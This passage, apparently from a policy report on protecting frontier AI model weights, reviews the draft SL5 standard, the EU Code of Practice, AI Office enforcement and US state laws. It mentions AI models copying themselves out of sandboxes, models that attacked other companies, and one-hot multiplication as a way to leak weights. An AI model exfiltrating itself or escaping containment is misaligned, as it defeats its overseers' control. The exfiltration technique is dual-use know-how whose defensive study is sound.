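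An SL5 enclave would work for a model that a company keeps to itself, such as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. It fails once the company sells access to the same weights from ordinary servers, because a state would attack those servers instead. Putting only Claude Mythos 5 in an enclave, for example, would add almost no protection while Fable 5 runs on the same weights elsewhere. A developer with an SL5 enclave would have to sell smaller models and keep the largest inside, or accept that releasing the largest would end its protection against states.

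A narrower design avoids some of these problems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models. They would use data diodes, which physically limit data to flowing in one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. RAND says companies could build such facilities today with proven technology, though limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most uses. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

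The proposal is consistent with RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was out of reach for models that interact with the internet, because it would remove most of that interaction. It is still a design, and RAND's next step is detailed engineering and prototypes, which could show whether the proven parts work together.

### What the draft requires of accelerators

Most of the draft's hardware rules concern accelerators in weight enclaves. They have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the server around them:

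| Required feature | What it is meant to stop | Position in NVIDIA's accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| A built-in identity and keys that the server can't read | Imitation accelerators | Present |
| Memory that the server can't read | A compromised operating system | Present, though outsiders can only partly test it |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Taps on the cables | Present in Blackwell, missing in Hopper |
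| Signed firmware and proof of what is running | Altered firmware | Present, but researchers bypassed the proof through the server's main processor |
| Signature checks on every program the accelerator runs | Malicious programs sent by the server | Accelerators check the firmware, while the main processor measures the serving program |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores | Probing of the open chip | RAND found no physical protection on the H100 in 2024 |

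NVIDIA's latest accelerators therefore meet many of the draft's requirements, but they fall short on protection against tampering and on checking programs. The draft suggests that a chip could erase its secrets when it detects tampering.

Signature checks on programs are hard to get right because operations that are harmless individually can leak weights in combination. For example, if an attacker has the accelerator multiply a table of weights by a list that is all zeros except for a single one, the result is one column of the table. By repeating this with the one in each position, the attacker can read the whole table using only ordinary multiplications.

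Approving each operation separately is not enough, so the draft suggests that the accelerator could accept operations only in an approved order, or run them as one sealed program that engineers have checked as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this is practical for training, inference and research. It is most likely to work for inference, which repeats the same steps for every token, while researchers keep inventing new ones.

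The draft standard also leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Chip makers have to include security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so developers need to state their requirements while the chip is still being designed. Customer demand seems to have influenced NVIDIA before, but a buyer who insists on tamper protection may have to wait for the next generation of chips.

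It is hard to tell whether a delivered chip is genuine and unaltered. The draft has companies test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for example by checking that they reject unsigned firmware. Other critical parts may need X-rays and electrical tests. Sampling is better at detecting widespread production faults than a few chips altered by a state. If ten chips in a delivery of 10,000 contain a backdoor, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and even then the test might not reveal the backdoor.

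Much of the supply-chain material lacks detail. Ten of the 43 controls begin with an instruction to apply SP 800-161, NIST's general guide to supply-chain risk, and add only a sentence or two on how to apply it at Security Level 5. Companies must also keep a list of their direct suppliers and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. They should buy critical parts from more than one source "where feasible", but this often isn't feasible for frontier accelerators.

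### Vetting staff without a government

The draft sorts every job into one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary employees to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Obligations increase with access. Employees at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4 they must also give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff remain under restrictions after they leave the company. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must always be present. Everyone else, including a technician replacing a broken accelerator, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time. A large cluster needs frequent repairs, so the company would need many custodians, which would give a state more people it could recruit.

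The company screens everyone with a questionnaire modelled on the SF-86, the form for US security clearances. For the two highest levels, it also interviews candidates and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

A private company can copy the government's form, but it can check only the sources that the law lets it use. Suppose a foreign intelligence service trains a young engineer, keeps her record clean and helps her get a job at an AI developer. Her degree is real, her references are sincere and she has no debts. The one fact that would expose her, a meeting with an intelligence officer five years ago, might be in a government's files, which the company can't see. RAND's experts expected the most capable states to succeed at this kind of attack.

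*SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes private vetting as "inherently limited". It relies on two-person approval to partly compensate, and says companies may need the government's help. Under *Personnel Screening*, part of the SL5 Task Force's June update, a company can either form a partnership in which the government investigates staff under its existing powers, or use the SenL system on its own. The task force considers the partnership stronger but says it may need new legal authority. It also describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research.

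Neither option is simple for companies that hire worldwide. US security clearances are normally for citizens only, and AI developers employ many foreign researchers. The draft has no agreed way to screen people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff, and several leading developers are headquartered in California.

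### Whether a company can hold out against a state

Staff vetting is the clearest case for government involvement, but there are others. Government agencies and their contractors can buy encryptors certified to a higher standard than the draft requires, and can use a programme of trusted chip suppliers that is closed to most private buyers. Government officials accredit intelligence agencies' secure rooms, while the draft lets a company's security chief certify the company's own rooms. The draft questions whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

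Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, argues that AI is becoming part of the US economy and defence while AI systems face both expert state hackers and weaker attackers whom AI will strengthen. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) also argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

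The argument is strong for measures that only a government can provide, such as access to intelligence files, which a company cannot buy. However, officials who vet the staff and certify the buildings also gain influence over who may work on the models, so a developer that worries about its own government may find this protection less reassuring.

Some people, including some of RAND's experts, doubt that even this would be enough. The case of Ana Montes lends them some support. She spied for Cuba while working in US intelligence, even though she had passed the kind of vetting that private companies wish they could copy.

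But a developer doesn't have to keep its weights secret forever. If freely available models catch up within a year, delaying a theft by a year provides most of the protection the developer needs. The outbound limit and the signed code help because they slow down even an attacker who is already inside. Delay protects well against operations that start when a model is announced, but a state that prepared years earlier, for instance by planting an employee or altering equipment, could still steal each new model soon after training.

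Other sceptics think the measures might work but expect companies to refuse them. An isolated network makes everyday research slower, and strict supply-chain rules could keep a developer from buying the newest chips. A company under commercial pressure may adopt a weaker substitute and call it equivalent. The draft makes this easier by not specifying important figures. It requires a limit on the outbound data rate that makes theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales", and a company could decide that 12 days is acceptable and set the limit at a megabyte a second. A later version could prevent this by specifying the minimum time it must take to transfer out the full weights.

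Hired testers could find many of the weaknesses in a finished SL5 system, but they don't have a state's stock of unpublished flaws or its trained agents. If their attack failed, that would show that the system is good but not that it meets the definition of SL5. A government's own hackers could test the system more realistically, which is another reason for a partnership.

### Use by developers and the missing price

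The standard was still at version 0.1 after its June 2026 update, and its authors expect significant changes. Engineers from frontier developers helped to write it. The MATS profile says the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with some of those developers. *Securing AI from exfiltration* says a separate group, Intelligence Security Lab, is working on highly secure clusters.

Taking part in this work does not commit a developer to SL5. Google DeepMind's framework goes no higher than SL4, and Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 plus protection against its most trusted insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier companies' security is broadly equivalent to SL3, two levels below the draft's target. That is an outsider's judgement. Anthropic does not claim to stop all the insiders that SL3 covers.

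The draft doesn't estimate the cost of an SL5 facility. The shielding and guards are probably easier to price than the lost research time, which depends on how many experiments need the protected weights and how quickly the company can approve new code. The mock data centres could help to measure both if developers run real research in them. The cost will also depend on timing, because a company still designing a data centre can add shielding and room for an enclave, while one that has already built its data centre may have to start again.

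## The EU Code of Practice and US state laws

The EU's AI Act is mandatory, unlike RAND's levels, the developers' policies and the draft SL5 standard. Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations falls into this category. These companies must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, but Article 55 doesn't define "adequate".

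The EU published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the duty into a commitment. A company that signs the Code decides which attackers it will stop and puts in place a list of measures or their equivalents. The Code calls the weights "parameters".

### A goal the company writes itself

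The company must define a Security Goal that names the attackers its safeguards are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The goal must also reflect what the company's models can do now and what they will probably be able to do later.

This requirement is outcome-based, but the company defines much of the outcome itself. The Code doesn't specify a budget, staff size or skill level for its groups of attackers, as RAND does for its attacker classes, so "non-state external threats" could mean a hobbyist or a criminal group with a million dollars. The Security Goal measure also doesn't specify which insiders count. A goal like that of Anthropic's ASL-3 arguably satisfies the wording because it includes some insiders, even though it leaves out employees with access to systems that process weights.

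Nation-states come under "other expected threat actors". A small company could reasonably argue that no intelligence service wants its model. A leading developer would find that harder to argue, especially one like Anthropic, whose policy recommends roughly SL4 for models that can automate research.

Other parts of the Code discourage companies from setting the goal too low. A company must define and justify in advance how much risk from theft it will accept, and its safeguards must keep the risk within that limit, with a safety margin in case someone gets around them. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has dealt with the problem, so poor weight security could stop a release. But the company judges this itself, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can only question its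 judgement afterwards.

### The measures in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 of the Code lists security objectives and names at least one measure for each. These are the ones that matter most for weights:

| Objective | Measure named in the Code |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy | A secure internal register of all devices and locations that hold the weights |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management on every device that stores weights, with alerts |
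| Protect weights in storage and transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, and keys stored on a Trusted Platform Module |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| Keep intruders away from the machines | Entry only for staff who need it, and regular searches for unauthorised people and devices |
| Make exfiltration through an interface harder | Hardened interfaces, for example with a limit on output |
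| Stop people from taking a job to reach the weights | Background checks on employees and contractors who have access or might get it |
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems |
| Find gaps in network and physical security | Frequent simulated attacks "as appropriate" |

The list also includes phishing filters, software updates, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, tests of employees' integrity and a team that responds to alerts. At least every six months, the company must check which people and programs have permission to use the weights.

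Most of these measures also appear in RAND's lists for SL2 and SL3, but the Code gives far fewer numbers. It sets a key length and an interval for checking permissions, but doesn't specify how many people may copy the weights, how many copies may exist or how much data may leave. A company that caps output at ten kilobytes a second and one that caps it at a gigabit a second could both say they limit output, though the higher cap would hardly slow a thief.

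The Security Goal is meant to deal with such cases. A company has not kept its commitment if the attackers it named would still get its weights, even if it has put every measure on the list in place. It also has to adopt each listed measure or replace it with one that achieves the same objective, even if it believes it can stop those attackers in its own way.

The rule on replacing measures prevents some of the problems of a fixed list. For example, a Trusted Platform Module is a small security chip that belongs to one computer, so a developer with thousands of servers may prefer to keep its master key in a separate hardware security module, as described for SL3. This departs from the Code's wording but should protect the key at least as well, so the developer can use it and explain why.

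Other replacements are harder to justify. For example, a company might want to monitor its staff closely instead of checking their backgrounds. The Code aims to protect the weights from people who seek a job in order to steal them. Monitoring doesn't prevent the company from hiring such a person, though it might catch them later.

The company must explain its choices in a Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market. According to Samwald and colleagues, the report must describe the Security Goal, all the security measures, how they meet the goal, and why any replacement measures are good enough. It must also describe how closely the measures follow international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the Code mentions.

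The phrase "as appropriate" weakens several of the measures. This flexibility is sensible for confidential computing, because a strict rule might have forced developers to stop using accelerators from companies other than NVIDIA. It is harder to justify for outside security reviews, which the Code requires only if a company's own expertise is inadequate. Each company judges its own expertise, so those that overestimate their security teams, and most need a review, may not get one.

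### When the duty applies

The commitment covers the whole life of a model, including its development. Companies may introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable, so an early checkpoint can have weaker protection than a finished model.

A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would have no need to steal it. If the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, many closed models will qualify for the exemption within about a year of their release. By then their developer will usually have a newer model to protect.

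The exemption has no rule for comparing models with different strengths. A closed model might be worse than an open one at mathematics and general knowledge but better at finding software flaws, so a thief who wanted it for hacking would still gain something. The safer reading is that the exemption applies only if the open model is better in every way that matters for serious harm, but the text doesn't state this.

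For other models, the duty ends when the weights become publicly available for download or the company securely deletes them. Read literally, this means that if a thief posts a model's weights online, the company no longer has to protect that model under the Code. This makes sense for the leaked weights, which are no longer secret, but the company may still hold an unleaked helpful-only version or a stronger successor.

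Models that a company never puts on the market are harder to supervise. The company has to describe its general approach in a Safety and Security Framework, which also covers models it is developing or using. But the Model Report, which describes weight security in detail, is due before a model goes on the market. A company may therefore never have to submit one for a model it keeps internal, as Anthropic has so far done with Model 2.

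The Code can also increase the number of people with access close to the weights. It calls for companies to give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, and in some cases to a model's activations and logits. For the evaluations, the company must account for the added security risk and protect against it, and the evaluators need suitable information security of their own. A reviewed interface, like the one RAND suggests for researchers, would help with both requirements.

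### How the third draft differed

An earlier version did name RAND's SL3 as a minimum. In March 2025 the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote, would have required companies to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The final text differs in several other ways:

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
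|---|---|---|
| Minimum goal | RAND's SL3 or equivalent | Set by the company, within broad groups of attackers |
| State attackers | At least SL4 or equivalent if the company reasonably foresees OC4 attackers | Included if the company expects them |
| Listed measures | Examples | Required, unless the company replaces them |
| Standards such as NIST SP 800-53 | Measures had to accord with them | The company reports how far it follows them |
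| What the company protects | Unreleased weights, algorithmic insights, training data and training code | The model and its physical infrastructure |
| Weaker models | No exemption | Exempt if a downloadable model is more capable |
| End of the duty | Secure deletion or a decision to release | Secure deletion or public availability |

In a note to the third draft, the experts explained that people had criticised the second draft's security measures as too prescriptive. The third draft therefore set an outcome, the SL3 goal, and left the means to the companies. The final version dropped the fixed outcome and made the list of measures binding again, though it allowed replacements.

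The draft cited the SL3 security "goal", so it meant RAND's definition of the level and not the benchmark. Every company would have had to stop at least the same attackers, and outsiders could have compared the companies.

The change affected at least two developers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard protects against fewer insiders than SL3, and Google DeepMind's policy recommended only SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons. The draft would have required both companies to raise their targets or show that their own measures were equivalent, whereas the final Code lets each set a goal closer to its existing policy and defend it to the AI Office.

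The removal of algorithmic insights is also significant. The draft told companies to protect assets such as training code and research notes, but the final list, which protects weights in detail, no longer mentions them. It also omits the draft's suggestion to store weights on machines that hold only equally sensitive material, which is one of RAND's main safeguards at SL3.

Some changes made the Code stricter. A measure on the final list is harder to ignore than an example. The duty now ends only when the weights are public, whereas the draft would have let a company relax its defences as soon as it decided to release a model, perhaps weeks before doing so.

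### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code is optional, but Article 55 binds a company either way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that don't follow the Code can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Code also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory mainly gains a clearer idea of what the AI Office will look for.

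By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. All five committed companies are on the Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to weights. Like the others, Meta must protect the weights of any closed model that falls under Article 55, but it must make its own case that its protection is adequate.

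The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. This later deadline covers Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to begin by discussing concerns with a company informally, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these fail, it can use formal powers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a company restrict or withdraw a model.

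The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission used its formal powers within a month. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

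It is unclear how many of the companies had to answer questions about security. Borak's report suggests that the requests together covered safety, security and training. But Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one sent to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and the other sent to an unstated number of companies about how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, three days after Borak reported them, so its account may be inexact on other points too.

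Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had asked only selected developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright because it had already been in close dialogue with others. Her explanation fits the distinction between the two sets. A company's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that the Commission has overlooked it or is satisfied with its security.

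The Commission at first declined to name any recipients. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission was still reviewing the replies at that point. As Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out, a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law, and the Commission had not announced any penalties.

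A request for information is a good way to check a company against the Code's list, because the office can ask for its register of devices, its latest check of permissions and the results of its simulated attacks. A company risks a fine if its answers are false or incomplete, so they should be more reliable than a voluntary blog post.

The office is less well equipped to find out whether the safeguards work. It can evaluate a model, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for such tests. The tests can show how dangerous a model is, and therefore how strong its protection should be, but not whether a cleaner can reach the server or an engineer can copy a checkpoint. Mondaq mentions inspections of companies' premises only for certain AI systems, not for models. An official who doubts a company's account of its data centre may have to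 rely on more documents or an outside review.

Staff numbers also limit the AI Office. It has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Those 40 also have to deal with weapons, manipulation and loss of control, with support from the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, a developer with 3,000 employees would have a larger security team than the entire AI Office. The office can't examine every control at every company, so it has to choose which ones to check.

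The office also seems to have other priorities. Its questions followed cases in which models attacked other companies, and Rhein-Zeitung describes its work since August as checking that large models are under control and don't launch cyberattacks on their own. That work overlaps with weight security because a model that can break out of a test environment might also copy out its own weights. But a developer could fix its test environments and still leave the weights where a dishonest employee could steal them.

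### California's published frameworks

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code might influence what governments and companies elsewhere expect of frontier developers. California chose a lighter approach with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

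Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" most naturally means that the public can't download the weights, which would include the weights of commercial models such as Claude.

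SB 53 requires companies to publish a description of their weight security, but it doesn't specify which attackers they must be able to stop, name any safeguard or require an outside audit of that security. A company could therefore comply with modest defences if those were what its framework described.

The description has some legal force because companies must follow their frameworks. If a company wrote that two people approve every copy of its weights and then let engineers make copies on their own, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same rule gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to use "industry-leading security". The law also lets companies leave out details that would endanger their security or trade secrets, which is reasonable but makes vague frameworks harder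 to criticise.

SB 53 reveals little about actual thefts of weights. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration counts only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might not have to report it. The EU Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, as an incident in its own right and gives signatories five days to report it.

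### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally came closer than SB 53 to requiring a security outcome. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to write down reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections for their models that, if successfully implemented, would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access leading to critical harm, including by sophisticated attackers. A developer that described obviously weak defences would not have met this requirement.

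Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Like that law, it now relies mainly on developers publishing how they manage risks. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

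The effect of Illinois's SB 315 on weight security can be judged in the same way as that of the other two, by whether it names attackers that a company must stop, requires particular safeguards, or only requires a description. If it requires an audit, the auditor's task matters most. An auditor who tries to reach the weights would provide much better evidence than one who only confirms that the company followed its own procedures, as in Anthropic's yearly check.

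### The withdrawn diffusion rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a more prescriptive but short-lived rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which controlled exports of advanced chips. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models for the first time, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies that wanted general permission to run large data centres abroad had to accept security conditions, which drew on existing government standards such as FedRAMP and covered computer systems, buildings and staff.

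Under this rule, a company would have had to show that it met the conditions before it got permission, whereas the AI Office and the state authorities mostly act after a company has built its systems. Refusing permission is also simpler than proving a violation. But the rule was about exports, so it would have protected weights in a foreign data centre while doing little to stop a thief from taking the same model from a server in California.

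In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Developers never had to meet its security conditions, so there is no record of how much they would have cost or whether they would have made weights harder to steal.
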